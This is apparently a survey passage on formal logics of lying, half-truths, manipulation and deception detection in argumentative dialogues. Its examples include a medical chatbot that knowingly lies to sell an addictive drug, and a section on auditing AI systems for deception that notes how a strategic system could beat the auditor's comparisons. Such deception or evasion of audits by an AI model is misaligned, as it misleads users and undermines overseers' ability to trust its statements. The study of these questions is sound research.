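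A fully rational persuader ignores the guidance and looks for any profile that satisfies the codex. Even a circle of lies is then useless, and a lone persuader's declaration gives no information about the truth.

With two persuaders, one of them may also work out how the target compares declarations. If the truth is 110 and Con says so, Pro can declare 010 instead of 100. Con's codex leads from 010 to 110, so the target hears exactly what it would hear if 010 were true, and it gives Pro the prize. In six of the table's eight rows, the undeserving persuader can win with such a lie if the other is honest. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a persuader can gain by outsmarting the procedure. They assume that the parties don't think about each other's actions, and the target doesn't tell the parties what happens when their claims conflict. A target who used the method often would find that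 hard to keep secret. Rubinstein doubts that anyone uses these procedures exactly as described, and the paper claims no applications.

### From a claim back to the truth

Conradie and colleagues keep the link between lies and truth but don't require it to come from a codex. They name their theory after the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser. The biblical historian Baruch Halpern reads such kings' inscriptions by asking what was the least a king could have done to make his claim. "I conquered Egypt" might describe a raid on a border post in Sinai. The method assumes that the king exaggerated his campaigns but didn't invent them, because his audience knew too much. His lies are therefore limited by other people's knowledge, whereas Bob's and Carol's were limited by their own search.

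In the formal version, a persuader has a *winning set* W of states that they want the target to believe in. A *Tiglath-Pileser relation* R links each true state to the states that the persuader might declare. It must meet three conditions:

- every true state has at least one possible declaration;
- if the true state is in W, the persuader declares it truthfully;
- if it is not in W, either every possible declaration is in W or the persuader can only tell the truth.

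The states can be anything, not just lists of yes/no facts. The declarations from Glazer and Rubinstein's search also meet these conditions, since a persuader who finds no accepted profile tells the truth. A target who knows R and hears a declaration concludes that the truth is one of the states that R links to that declaration. For example, with the rules v₁ → v₃, v₂ → v₁ and v₃ → v₂, a target who hears 111 can conclude that at least two of the facts are true.

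Conradie and colleagues also explain in these terms why the method with Pro and Con works. Suppose the two winning sets together cover every state and both persuaders always find a declaration in their own winning set. Then the one-way cheating principle works exactly when no two true states can produce the same pair of declarations. This requires at least as many pairs as states. With four states, one favouring A and three favouring B, there are only three pairs, so the target can't always tell the states apart. If the target hears a pair that no state should produce, the target can tell that somebody has departed from the expected relation.

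### Who reasons about whom

What a declaration reveals also depends on how far each side reasons about the other. Conradie and colleagues call a persuader *strategic* if they may depart from R to exploit the target's reasoning, and a target strategic if they don't simply believe what they hear. They distinguish five cases, which the table applies to a made-up king who has done nothing, carried out a raid or made a conquest, and who wants people to believe he made a conquest. Under R, he claims a conquest after a raid but admits it when he has done nothing.

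| Case | King | Target | King's claim if he did nothing | Target's conclusion from "conquest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | follows R | believes him | nothing | conquest |
| 1 | strategic, and knows that the target believes him | believes him | conquest | conquest |
| 2 | follows R | works back from R | nothing | raid or conquest |
| 3 | strategic, and knows that the target works back from R | works back from R, wrongly assuming that he follows it | conquest | raid or conquest |
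| 4 | strategic, and knows how the target used to reason | knows that he is strategic | conquest | none |

In case 2 the target's conclusion always includes the truth. In case 3 the target reasons in the same way but can be wrong, because the king has anticipated this reasoning. In case 4 the target knows not to rely on R but has nothing to replace it with. It can learn more only by making a further assumption about the king's goal.

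### The banker's lunch

The target may also have to learn the relation while the persuader is talking. Conradie and colleagues give a procedure for this and apply it to a story from Amsterdam around 1950. A director of a large bank invited a small textile trader, who normally dealt with much more junior staff, to lunch. The director asked for the trader's views on the economy and, over dessert, mentioned in passing that a firm, one of the trader's important clients, was doing very well.

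The model uses five statements:

- k: the bank knows current business conditions (the trader can't check this)
- p: the bank solves its clients' problems (he can check this)
- q: the bank asks him about the economy (he can check this)
- f: the firm is solid (he can't check this)
- n: clients need the bank more than it needs each of them (he infers this from the rest)

He also starts with two background rules. If the bank is knowledgeable and solves problems, clients need it more than it needs them (k ∧ p → n). If the bank asks for his opinion, clients do not need it more than it needs them (q → ¬n).

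1. *Earlier dealings.* The bank has presented itself as knowledgeable and has solved problems, so the trader has heard k and p. He learns the codex {k, p → k}, which means that the bank wants to appear knowledgeable. From his background rules he infers n.
2. *The lunch.* The director asks questions, which implies that the bank is not knowledgeable, and praises the firm. The trader has now heard q, ¬k and f, and infers ¬n.
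3. *The break.* The new inference ¬n contradicts n, and ¬k contradicts the codex he has learned. Without such a break, he would accept what he could check and leave the rest open. Now he needs another way to treat ¬k and f.
4. *The conclusion.* An ordinary trader reasons that the bank would damage its own image only if the truth forced it to, so he believes both ¬k and f. A strategic trader asks what could be worth such an expensive lunch. He decides that the director wanted to plant a claim that he couldn't check, and believes the opposite of both, k and ¬f.

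The real trader belonged to the second kind. He said he wanted to wash his hands, ran down to the street to find a telephone, and told his office to stop deliveries to the firm and reclaim its goods. The firm went bankrupt two weeks later. The bank was its main creditor and had the right to sell any stock on the firm's premises before other creditors got anything.

The formal steps reproduce his conclusion, but they don't show that it was justified. The model doesn't calculate the cost of the lunch or the bank's possible gain, and its rule for strategic targets reverses every claim that the target can't check. Conradie and colleagues mention that a finer rule could treat such claims separately. If the firm had been sound and the director sincere, the same rule would have led the trader to cut off a good client. A director who expected the reversal could also have exploited it by criticising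 the firm, much as Ann could manipulate John if he always believed the opposite of what she said. The break also depends on a doubtful background rule, q → ¬n, which is false in the state that Conradie and colleagues take to be true, because there the bank asks questions and its clients still need it more than it needs them.

The paper's other case study follows Halpern's reading of the biblical story of King David. The narrator excuses David over a series of suspicious deaths, but then admits that David arranged the killing of Uriah, whose wife later bore Solomon. An ordinary reader trusts this damaging admission and, with it, the claim that Solomon was David's son. A strategic reader concludes that David did not arrange the killing and that Solomon was not David's son.

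### A proposal for auditing AI systems

In their introduction, Conradie and colleagues suggest that people who supervise AI systems could use the framework to audit and probe a system for deception, treating the system as a strategic persuader and themselves as the target. They report no test of this suggestion, and neither of their case studies involves an AI system.

An auditor would first have to learn how a particular system's false statements depend on the truth. Conradie and colleagues leave methods for estimating such relations from large amounts of data to later research, and suggest authors' books, party manifestos and court rulings as possible sources. The auditor also couldn't rely on the limited search that makes a codex work, because with three yes/no facts a program can check all eight profiles and declare one that passes. Comparing the statements of two systems with opposed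 interests would run into the problem in the last column of Pro and Con's table if either system worked out how the auditor compares them. A constraint like the one on Assyrian kings seems more promising, since it comes from what the auditor can independently check and holds however well the system searches. Other researchers use argumentation frameworks to look for dishonesty in the arguments themselves.

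## Separating honest persuasion from lying, deception and manipulation

In the example with the five keys, we could use the logic to work out what John came to believe but not whether he would agree to the swap, because it didn't represent what he wanted. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) connects an agent's beliefs with its desires and choices, and then defines persuasion, deception and other kinds of influence in the same language.

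Their example has a different John and Ann. John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website tells him that a certain drug removes all pain and never causes dependency, although the bot knows that the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and starts taking it. His wife, Ann, finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so John stops taking them.

### From John's beliefs to his choice

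Beliefs in this logic are about *histories*. A history is an endless sequence of steps, each of which specifies what every agent does. An agent knows whatever is true in all the histories it cannot rule out. It considers some of these histories plausible, and believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(plausibleᵢ → φ)

Each history is also good, bad or neutral for each agent. For John, a history is good if he ends up with neither pain nor addiction, neutral if he ends up in pain but not addicted, and bad if he ends up addicted.

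An *optimistic* agent picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other available action. A *pessimistic* agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead. Once John believes the bot, he takes the drug under either rule, because he expects a good history if he takes it and a neutral one if he doesn't. If the bot had honestly said that the drug is addictive for some people, a pessimistic John would refuse the drug, but an optimistic John would still take it, because the best plausible outcome would still be good. A persuader must therefore know how the target chooses, as well as what the target believes, to predict the effect of a warning.

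The definitions also need some notation for what agents bring about:

- [p:del]φ is true when the persuader's choice guarantees φ, whatever anybody else does, and φ was not inevitable.
- [t:rat]φ is true when the target's choice guarantees φ, provided that the target is rational.
- Xφ is true when φ holds at the next step.
- K\*ₚφ is true when the persuader knows φ, given the choice the persuader is making.

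| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Influence | K\*ₚ[p:del]X[t:rat]φ |
| Persuasion | K\*ₚ[p:del]XBₜφ |
| Deception | persuasion, and BₚX¬φ |
| Malevolent deception | deception, and BₚX(Bₜφ → badₜ) |
| Benevolent deception | deception, and BₚX(Bₜφ → goodₜ) |

A persuader therefore knowingly sees to it that the target will believe φ, and a deceiver does so while believing that φ is false. Deception is *reckless* if the deceiver knows neither that the belief will be good for the target nor that it will be bad. Bonnet and colleagues also prove that a persuader influences the target to take an action if the persuader convinces the target that this action may turn out well and that no other action will, and knows that the target will be optimistic and able to take it.

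The bot convinces John that taking the drug is his only good option and knows that he is optimistic, so it influences him to take it. Its deception is malevolent because it also knows that the drug causes addiction. These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions, one of which is that the bot knows John will believe what it suggests. The logic classifies what happened but does not explain why John trusted the bot.

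Ann influences John by *regimentation*, which means changing the options available to somebody. The paper describes regimentation only in words, but Ann's act fits the formula for influence. With the pills gone, John can only do nothing, so doing nothing is trivially his rational choice. Ann's act counts as influence only because [t:rat] does not require the target to have an alternative.

Two features of these definitions would matter in an audit of a persuader. First, persuasion requires the persuader to know that the target will be convinced. An adviser whose best strategy has a 0.8 chance of success therefore doesn't persuade anybody in this sense, even when the strategy works, and a liar who only hopes to be believed doesn't deceive. Second, the test for malevolence is too broad, because an implication is true whenever its second part is true. A nurse who tells a dying patient a comforting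 falsehood, and expects a bad outcome whatever the patient believes, counts as a malevolent deceiver.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) draws on work in social science to define manipulation as deliberately using another agent as an instrument while making sure that the victim doesn't find out.

Their logic separates what an agent deliberately brings about, written Dᵢφ here, from everything its actions lead to, written Eᵢφ. Somebody who crashes a car to claim the insurance, and kills a passer-by, has deliberately brought about the crash but not the death. In its basic form, manipulation is then

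Dₚ(Eₜφ ∧ ¬KₜDₚEₜφ)

In manipulation, the persuader deliberately brings it about both that the target's actions lead to φ and that the target doesn't know the persuader is doing this. The full formula also allows for other things the persuader deliberately does at the same time. There are eight variants, depending on whether the manipulator makes the target do something or prevents it, whether the target acts deliberately, and whether the influence is hidden from the target's knowledge or from the target's beliefs. If the target correctly suspects the influence but isn't sure of it, the influence is hidden from knowledge but not from belief, so the target is deceived only in the weaker sense.

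The same notation distinguishes manipulation from its neighbours:

| Term | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | DₚBₜφ | convincing somebody of a claim |
| Source concealment | Dₚ(Bₜφ ∧ ¬KₜDₚBₜφ) | a trader who starts a rumour to move a share price |
| Credible lie | Bₚ¬φ ∧ Dₚ(Bₜφ ∧ ¬KₜBₚ¬φ) | a liar who hides their disbelief |
| Coercion | Dₚ(Dₜφ ∧ KₜDₚDₜφ) | a robber who makes sure the victim sees the gun |

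Manipulation doesn't require a false statement. In the paper's main example, an online seller tells a customer that the product is the best available and adds that the customer is free to check. The seller says this to build trust and so make a sale. Because the customer can't tell whether the seller is trying to influence the purchase, this is manipulation even if the product is excellent.

Leturc and Bonnet say that ordinary advertising is not manipulation, because buyers can see what the advertiser wants. Under the definition, if John realises that the bot is trying to sell him the drug, the bot deceives him but doesn't manipulate him. Ann does manipulate him if she takes care that he doesn't find out who moved the pills. Hidden influence and harmful influence differ, so a rule against one will not cover every case of the other.

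### Lies, bullshit and half-truths

Neither of these logics represents what the persuader says. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) does so by combining the belief operator with two others. Iₚσ means that the persuader intends σ, and Cσ means that the persuader communicates σ to the target.

| Category | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | Cσ ∧ Bₚσ |
| Lie about truth | Cσ ∧ Bₚ¬σ ∧ IₚBₜσ |
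| Lie about truthfulness | Cσ ∧ Bₚ¬σ ∧ IₚBₜBₚσ |
| Bullshit | Cσ ∧ ¬Bₚσ ∧ ¬Bₚ¬σ |
| Withholding information | ¬Cσ ∧ Bₚσ ∧ Iₚ¬Bₜσ |
| Half-truth, from σ to δ | Cσ ∧ Bₚσ ∧ IₚBₜσ ∧ ¬BₚBₜδ ∧ BₚBₜ(σ → δ) ∧ Bₚ¬δ ∧ ¬C¬δ ∧ IₚBₜδ |

The two definitions of a lie come from the philosopher James Mahon, and differ in what the liar wants the target to believe. Suppose a crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover agent, but the agent doesn't realise that the boss knows. The boss tells him that there are no informers in the organisation. He can't expect the agent to believe that, but he can intend the agent to think that the boss believes it. Under both definitions, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false.

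Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is talk by somebody who doesn't care whether it is true. The paper's example is a consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without any view on whether they are a good investment. A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record withholds information. The long formula describes a man, again called John, who truthfully tells his girlfriend Mary that he has a permanent job, although he knows that his employer is almost bankrupt. He expects and wants her to conclude that his income is stable.

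Sakama and colleagues prove several properties of these categories:

- If a speaker communicates σ and intends the target to believe it, the communication is sincere, a lie about truth, or bullshit.
- Adding a sincere statement to a lie about truth produces a longer lie. The bot's message about the drug is a lie even though the drug does relieve pain.
- A lie about σ also withholds ¬σ, and a half-truth that leads to δ also withholds ¬δ.
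- Nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs, because agents in this logic always know whether they believe something.

A half-truth counts as sincere under the first of these results, because its formula includes all the conditions for sincere communication. A rule against insincere statements therefore cannot exclude half-truths.

Sakama and colleagues also say that a half-truth can stop being one when the speaker adds another true statement. This is true in everyday life, where John could repair his half-truth by telling Mary about the company's finances, but it doesn't follow from their formula. If Mary believes that a permanent job implies a stable income, then in classical logic she also believes that a permanent job *and a company close to bankruptcy* imply one. Every other condition remains true, so by the formula John is still telling a half-truth. Only a statement that implied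 "my income is not stable" would change this. To represent how a caveat blocks an inference, the logic would need implications with exceptions, or arguments that attack one another.

All these categories depend only on the speaker's state of mind and on what the speaker says. For Sakama and colleagues, deception is a dishonest act that succeeds, as when a lie about σ causes the target to believe σ. A persuader can therefore check its own honesty without knowing whether it was believed. (How a target might detect dishonesty is a separate problem.)

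They also recommend half-truths over withholding, withholding over bullshit, and bullshit over lying. They rank half-truths highest because the speaker at least says something true. This ranking is questionable for a persuader that models its target, because withholding may leave the target with no opinion, while a successful half-truth leaves the target with a false one.

### Four constraints on a persuader

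These definitions can be turned into rules for building an honest persuader. The following four are cumulative, so a persuader that obeys one of them also obeys those above it in the table. Suppose a bot that sells John's drug believes the following:

- The drug relieves back pain, and people can buy it without a prescription.
- It is addictive after two weeks of daily use, but a single pill is harmless.
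- Nobody became dependent on it in a trial, but the trial lasted only a week.
- The shop that runs the bot earns money from each sale.

John believes that drugs sold without a prescription are never addictive.

| Constraint | An utterance it forbids | An utterance it still permits | What the bot must know about John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you believe | "You can take it for as long as you like." | "Nobody in the trial became dependent", as a reason to think the drug isn't addictive | nothing |
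| Offer no argument you take to be defeated | the argument from the trial | "You can buy it without a prescription", as a reason to think it is easy to get | nothing |
| Do not lead the target to a conclusion you believe false | the remark about prescriptions | "It relieves back pain, but it is addictive after two weeks of daily use." | what he will infer |
| Do not conceal your goal | the same advice, if the bot leaves out the shop's interest so that John won't notice it | the same advice after "I work for a shop that earns money if you buy this." | whether he knows the goal, or will understand the disclosure |

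The constraint on assertion rules out bullshit as well as lies. A weaker rule, "don't say what you believe to be false", would let the bot make any claim on which it had no opinion. A persuader with graded beliefs also needs a threshold for assertion, since believing a claim to degree 0.6 may not entitle it to assert the claim without qualification.

Honest persuasion needs the constraint on arguments because a persuader can argue badly from true premises. The murder suspect did this when he gave the detective a reply that he himself labelled "out" (defeated). To obey the constraint, a persuader evaluates each argument against everything it knows. It may still present one side of an open question, because an undecided argument isn't defeated. The program in the tuition-fees experiment always argued against the user's opinion, so it could obey the constraint only if its own evaluation left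 the question of fees open.

The constraint on false conclusions is stronger than a ban on deception. A statement is a half-truth only if the speaker intends the target to believe δ. If the bot mentions prescriptions only because John asked how to get the drug, it has no such intention, but it can still foresee his mistake. The constraint forbids the remark whether or not the bot intends the mistake, unless the bot adds a correction.

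This constraint cannot replace the rule about assertion. On its own, it would permit a lie that nobody believes, because such a lie leads to no false conclusion. It would even encourage some lies. In the key example, the John who distrusted Ann believed the opposite of whatever she said, so she could give him a true belief only by lying. Under both constraints, she could tell him nothing about the keys.

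The four constraints also permit much withholding. In the earlier example, a shy student agreed to join a programme because the adviser stopped before mentioning the weekly group meeting. If she has no view about whether there is a group, the adviser hasn't led her to a false conclusion, and the silence breaks none of the constraints. If she takes the silence to mean that there is no group, the adviser breaks the third. Sakama and colleagues note that people usually think withholding is wrong when there is a promise, a clear expectation or a professional duty to inform. A health adviser probably has such a duty, so it would need a further rule requiring it to mention facts that would change the target's decision.

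Disclosing the goal does not by itself make influence acceptable. A robber with a gun conceals nothing, so Leturc and Bonnet's logic classifies his act as coercion rather than manipulation.

### Avoiding false conclusions requires a model of the target

A persuader with no model of the target can't exploit what the target infers, but it can still mislead the target by accident. The half-truth formula contains the condition BₚBₜ(σ → δ), which means that the persuader believes the target will draw the inference from σ to δ. Without that belief, no statement counts as a half-truth. The target may still draw the inference, however, and a persuader that can't predict this has no means of preventing it.

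For example, another customer, Mia, doesn't share John's belief about prescriptions, but she thinks that a drug is either addictive from the first pill or not addictive at all.

| The bot says | What John falsely concludes | What Mia falsely concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "You can buy it without a prescription." | The drug isn't addictive. | nothing |
| "It is addictive after two weeks of daily use." | nothing | A single pill can make her addicted. |
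| "It is addictive after two weeks of daily use, but a single pill is harmless." | nothing | nothing |

The bot's own beliefs are the same in both conversations. A rule based only on those beliefs and the words spoken would treat John and Mia alike, so it would either permit a remark that misleads one of them or forbid a remark that is harmless to the other. Routine warnings don't solve this, because the warning that protects John misleads Mia. The last statement is safe for both, but the bot can recognise this only if it knows how each would misunderstand the shorter versions.

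A persuader that is unsure of the target's beliefs can use the same kind of test for both purposes. Write [σ]φ for "after the persuader says σ, φ is true". To be sure of persuading the target of g, the persuader needs

Bₚ[σ]Bₜg

To be sure of not causing a false belief, it needs

Bₚ[σ]¬Bₜδ, for every δ that it believes false and the target doesn't already believe.

The second test is much more demanding because persuasion involves a single goal, while a remark can mislead somebody about any number of things. A model that covers only what matters for the sale may be enough to persuade John but leave out what he wrongly infers about addiction. No model covers every possible misunderstanding, and a persuader cannot check for one it has never thought of.

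Questions can fill some of the gaps. The interviewing program described earlier asked people what they believed before it told them anything. The bot could also ask afterwards, "Do you think you could take this every day?", and correct a wrong answer. An honest persuader has a reason to ask this even when the sale is certain.

### Deception meant to protect people

A common objection to strict honesty is that some lies save lives. In the 1790s the writer Benjamin Constant argued that a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding has no right to the truth. Immanuel Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. He added that a liar is responsible for any harm that results, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true.

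*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) encodes this dispute as a logic program. Its example is a simplified version of Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, in which fascist soldiers ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon has moved to the cemetery. The program derives the consequences of each answer twice, once from Pablo's beliefs and once from the facts. It assigns −4 to a killing and −3 to harm to a person.

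| Pablo's answer | What he expects | Value he expects | What would actually happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At his family's house" | The soldiers kill Ramon. | −4 | They find nobody and harm Pablo. |
| "At the cemetery" | They find nobody and harm Pablo. | −3 | They kill Ramon. |
| "In Madrid", followed by an escape | They go to check, and Pablo gets away. | 0 | They don't believe him. |
| Silence | They harm Pablo. | −3 | They harm Pablo. |

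The program then judges the two lies by five standards:

| Standard | "In Madrid" | "At the cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie, and never enable a killing | forbidden | forbidden |
| Be honest, except to those who don't deserve the truth | permitted | permitted |
| Be honest, unless honesty would have worse consequences | permitted | permitted |
| Choose the best expected consequences | permitted, with the escape | forbidden |
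| Choose the best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

The two standards that allow exceptions agree here, but they disagree if the questioner is instead a friend of Pablo's who has a private motive for killing Ramon, though he is not a murderer by nature. Icard and colleagues find that the standard about deserving the truth forbids lying to this friend, while the standard about worse consequences permits it.

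That difference matters a great deal for persuaders that try to change people's behaviour. An adviser may be convinced that a stop-smoking programme will benefit Nadia, who would join if given a false promise but not if given an honest description. Because the adviser expects better consequences if she joins, it could excuse the promise under the standard about consequences. Almost any persuader who believes in its goal could excuse its lies in this way. The promise would still be wrong under the standard about deserving the truth, because Nadia has done nothing to forfeit the truth.

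The exception about consequences also compares a lie only with the honest answer, not with silence. Pablo expects "at the cemetery" and silence to have the same value, −3, yet the rule excuses the lie because the honest answer would be worse. Silence also satisfies both duties under the strictest standard, since it is not dishonest and does not help the killers. Silence has grave consequences for Pablo, but a chatbot can usually decline to answer with almost none. The murderer example therefore gives much less support for excusing lies by a program that sells painkillers or exercise classes.

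Pablo's second lie also shows the weakness in Bonnet and colleagues' definition of benevolent deception, which requires only that the deceiver *believes* that the false belief will be good for the target. Even a sincere protector can be wrong, and a deceived target is in a poor position to notice the error. Ann protected John by taking away his pills, which gave him no false belief about the drug. She could also have told him what she had done and why.

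None of this proves that a persuader should never lie to protect somebody. If silence would give away the hiding place and the questioner plainly intends murder, the case for Constant's exception is strong. A designer who accepts the exception still has to specify how a program would recognise such a questioner, since in Icard and colleagues' model somebody enters the fact that the questioner is a murderer.

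The framework also covers only outright assertions. It treats a statement as honest if the speaker believes it, and represents neither an intention to deceive nor beliefs about other people's beliefs. The bot's remark about prescriptions would therefore count as an honest truth. The framework also treats not believing a statement as disbelieving it, so it classifies bullshit as lying. Icard and colleagues leave richer models of belief and deception to future work.

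### Ethical limits for persuasive chatbots

The four constraints apply to claims and goals, but chatbots can also persuade in ways that don't depend on what they claim. Al Anaissy, Vesic and Nevejans list many such methods in *Towards Ethical Argumentative Persuasive Chatbots*. A chatbot may flatter its users, resemble them, speak as an authority, or make a small request before a large one. The remark "Well done for looking after your back" might be sincere and support no conclusion, but it can still make John more willing to buy.

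Al Anaissy and colleagues propose that the chatbot show the user a diagram of both sides' arguments at the end of the conversation. The diagram would also show which arguments attack or support one another, where they came from, and which persuasive methods the chatbot used. Users could then say whether they found the arguments ethical, and the designers could use their answers to improve the system.

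The diagram would help with two of the constraints, because it would show the user methods they hadn't noticed and make an argument easier to challenge by exposing its weaknesses. But it would arrive after the persuasion, when John may already have paid for the drug. It would also show only the arguments that somebody used, so it could miss a half-truth. The warning that the bot left out wouldn't appear, and neither would John's belief that drugs sold without a prescription aren't addictive, unless he had mentioned it.

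Openness may also make a chatbot less persuasive. Al Anaissy and colleagues describe an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which a chatbot asking for donations was more persuasive when people thought it was human. A designer who measures only success therefore has a reason to leave users unsure whether they are talking to a human. But in a study by Kaptein and colleagues, systems had more influence when users chose the persuasive strategy themselves than when the system predicted which one would suit them. Al Anaissy and colleagues expect openness to increase trust, and with it the chance of success, but they have not tested this with their diagram.

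They also argue that a chatbot cannot be responsible for its methods, because it doesn't form its own intentions or make its own choices. A theorem in Leturc and Bonnet's logic suggests where to look instead. If one agent deliberately brings it about that another agent's actions lead to φ, then the first agent's own actions lead to φ:

DᵢEⱼφ → Eᵢφ

Leturc and Bonnet use the theorem to argue that a manipulator shares responsibility for what the victim does. It applies equally to a company that deliberately builds a bot to sell John the drug, because the company's actions lead to the sale even though the bot wrote the message. If the company didn't foresee that the bot would lie, it didn't deliberately bring about the lie, so the theorem doesn't apply. A company could therefore avoid responsibility under this argument by not finding out how its bot persuades people, unless it has a duty to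 check.

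## Dishonest arguments and how they are detected

A customer who distrusts a sales bot has only the bot's statements and, at best, an estimate of its beliefs. *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* (Takahashi and Yokohama, 2016) describes a dialogue in which the target uses such an estimate to accuse the persuader of dishonesty, and the persuader can answer the charge. The paper returns to Alice, who wants Bob to apply with her to Charlie's laboratory. Her strategy for not failing depended on predicting Bob's knowledge, and now Bob has a prediction of her knowledge too.

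Takahashi and Yokohama study a speaker who gives an argument while hiding a second argument that attacks it. Earlier researchers concentrated on lies and bullshit, two of the classes of dishonesty in Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*.

### Suspicion and excuses

Each agent has an argumentation framework and a prediction of the other's framework. The model evaluates both with the grounded labelling, and uses them to define two terms:

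- An argument is *dishonest* if it is not "in" in the speaker's own framework.
- An argument is *suspicious* if it is not "in" in the hearer's prediction of the speaker's framework.

An argument can therefore be honest but suspicious, or dishonest but not suspicious. This standard of honesty is stricter than a ban on arguments the speaker considers defeated, because it also excludes arguments the speaker leaves undecided.

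The agents take turns to *assert* an argument, *suspect* the other of hiding one, or give an *excuse*. To suspect Alice, Bob names an argument that he thinks she has, that attacks something she said, and that is not "out" in his prediction. She must reply at once with an argument that attacks the one he named. If she can't, the dialogue ends and she counts as dishonest.

In the paper's example, Alice has these arguments:

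- A: they should apply, because Charlie is generous.
- B: they shouldn't, because Charlie is strict and Bob dislikes strict professors. This attacks A.
- C: Charlie isn't strict, because Alice got an excellent grade for a mediocre report. This attacks B.
- C\*: they should apply even though Charlie is strict, because he can help with Bob's promotion. This also attacks B.
- D: some students failed. This attacks C.

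For Alice, D and C\* are in, C and B are out, and A is in. Bob predicts that she has only A, B and D, so in his prediction B is in and A is out. The dialogue then goes as follows:

1. Alice asserts A, which is suspicious because B defeats it in Bob's prediction.
2. Bob accuses her of hiding B.
3. Alice offers C as an excuse. Bob adds C to his prediction, where D defeats it, so B is still in and A is still out.
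4. Bob accuses her of hiding D.
5. Alice has no answer to D, so she counts as dishonest.

Alice's opening argument was honest, since C\* counters the objection about strictness. But she defended the argument with C, which she knew was defeated. After Bob named D, she couldn't go back to C\*, because an excuse must address the latest accusation.

Takahashi and Yokohama compare this dialogue with two others. In one, Alice also has two more arguments, E and F. E is that the failures are only a rumour because the noticeboard showed that everybody passed, and F defeats E.

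| Alice's excuses | Are the excuses honest? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C | no | Bob exposes her |
| C\* | yes | Bob's suspicion is cleared |
| C, then E | no | Bob's suspicion is cleared |

The last excuse works because Bob's prediction doesn't include F. In his prediction, E defeats D, which reinstates C, and C defeats B. Clearing the suspicion isn't necessarily enough to persuade him, since he may have other objections to A in his own framework.

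### When an honest agent can clear herself

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that if Alice's latest argument is honest and Bob suspects it, she can always give an honest excuse. The main condition is that Bob's prediction contains only arguments that Alice really has. For the proof, suppose Alice's latest argument is A and Bob names B, which attacks it. Alice has B by the condition, and because A is in for her, B must be out. She must therefore accept some argument that attacks B, and she can offer it as her excuse. If Bob suspects that excuse too, the same reasoning gives her another.

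The proof does not account for one of the protocol's rules, which forbids an excuse if its attack on the accusation is part of a cycle. Suppose Alice's only argument against B is G. B attacks H, H attacks G, and an unattacked argument K attacks H. Then K is in, H is out, G is in, B is out and A is in, so A is honest. But the attacks run from G to B to H and back to G, so the rule forbids G as an excuse and Alice counts as dishonest. The result still holds for frameworks without cycles.

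Another theorem gives a condition for clearing any suspicious argument, honest or not. It applies when the arguments form a tree with the persuasion goal at the root. Roughly, Alice must be able to choose her replies so that she can answer every objection in Bob's prediction, including objections to those replies. A persuader with enough arguments can therefore be dishonest throughout and still clear herself, as Alice did with C and E.

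### How a false accusation arises

Bob's prediction can be wrong in two ways. One is that it leaves out something Alice has, as when he didn't know about C\*. He then wrongly suspects that her argument is dishonest, but she can explain herself.

The prediction can also include something that Alice lacks. Suppose Alice has never heard that Charlie is strict, and honestly recommends him as generous. Bob wrongly thinks she knows Charlie's reputation and accuses her of hiding it. Alice has no argument against B, because she never needed one, so she counts as dishonest. Replying "I didn't know that" doesn't count as an excuse, because it doesn't attack B. Takahashi and Yokohama acknowledge that an agent without an excuse counts as dishonest whether or not she was, and leave such predictions to later research. Allowing the reply would help only if Bob could judge whether to believe it, since a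 guilty Alice would say the same.

An accuser doesn't need a prediction of the opponent at the start. Kokusho and Takahashi noticed in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* that an agent can assert an argument, which adds it to that agent's prediction of the opponent, and later use the same argument to accuse the opponent. They point out that accusing is more advantageous than asserting, because an accused agent with no immediate answer loses.

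However, the rules don't take into account when the accused learned of the argument. Suppose Bob tells Alice that Charlie is about to retire, which she didn't know and can't answer. After her next move, he can accuse her of hiding it when she proposed the laboratory. She then loses as a deceiver, even though she was honest when she made the proposal. The theorem about honest excuses doesn't apply because it covers only accusations against her most recent argument.

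### Simulated dialogues with dishonest agents

Kokusho and Takahashi (2018) ran simulations to find out how much dishonesty helps. They used five trees of fewer than 20 arguments each, with sizes based on real arguments about a social issue. One agent had the whole tree and the other had about half of it. Only one agent had a prediction of the other. These choices gave four types of starting position, with 50 cases of each. The program ran every possible dialogue for each of the 200 cases, under seven versions of the protocol.

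The persuader won a dialogue if the target came to accept the goal or could not answer an accusation. Kokusho and Takahashi called the persuader *dominant* in a case if she won at least as many dialogues as she lost. The table gives the percentage of cases in which she was dominant. The target could be dishonest in all three versions shown. An agent could pass at any time in the "free" versions, but only when it had no other move in the "restricted" version.

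| Who has the whole tree | Who has a prediction | Honest persuader, free | Dishonest persuader, free | Dishonest persuader, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| persuader | persuader | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| target | target | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| persuader | target | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| target | persuader | 40% | 40% | 64% |

Letting the persuader be dishonest made her dominant in three more of the 200 cases. Making the target honest while the persuader stayed dishonest changed none of the percentages. The rule about passing had a much larger effect, adding twelve cases in one type and removing six in another.

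The paper describes these results inconsistently. It concludes that dishonest arguments affect the chance of success, but also says that the simulations showed no significant difference between honesty and dishonesty. It reports no statistical test. The figures support at most a small advantage for dishonest persuaders in these trees.

Kokusho and Takahashi also report that they could not identify a relationship between the outcome of a dialogue and the agents' initial frameworks. When both agents could be dishonest and pass freely, persuaders with the whole tree were dominant 36% of the time if they had a prediction and 62% of the time if they did not. Kokusho and Takahashi had expected a prediction to help the persuader. They suspect that the shape of the target's framework explains this result, but they did not find which features matter.

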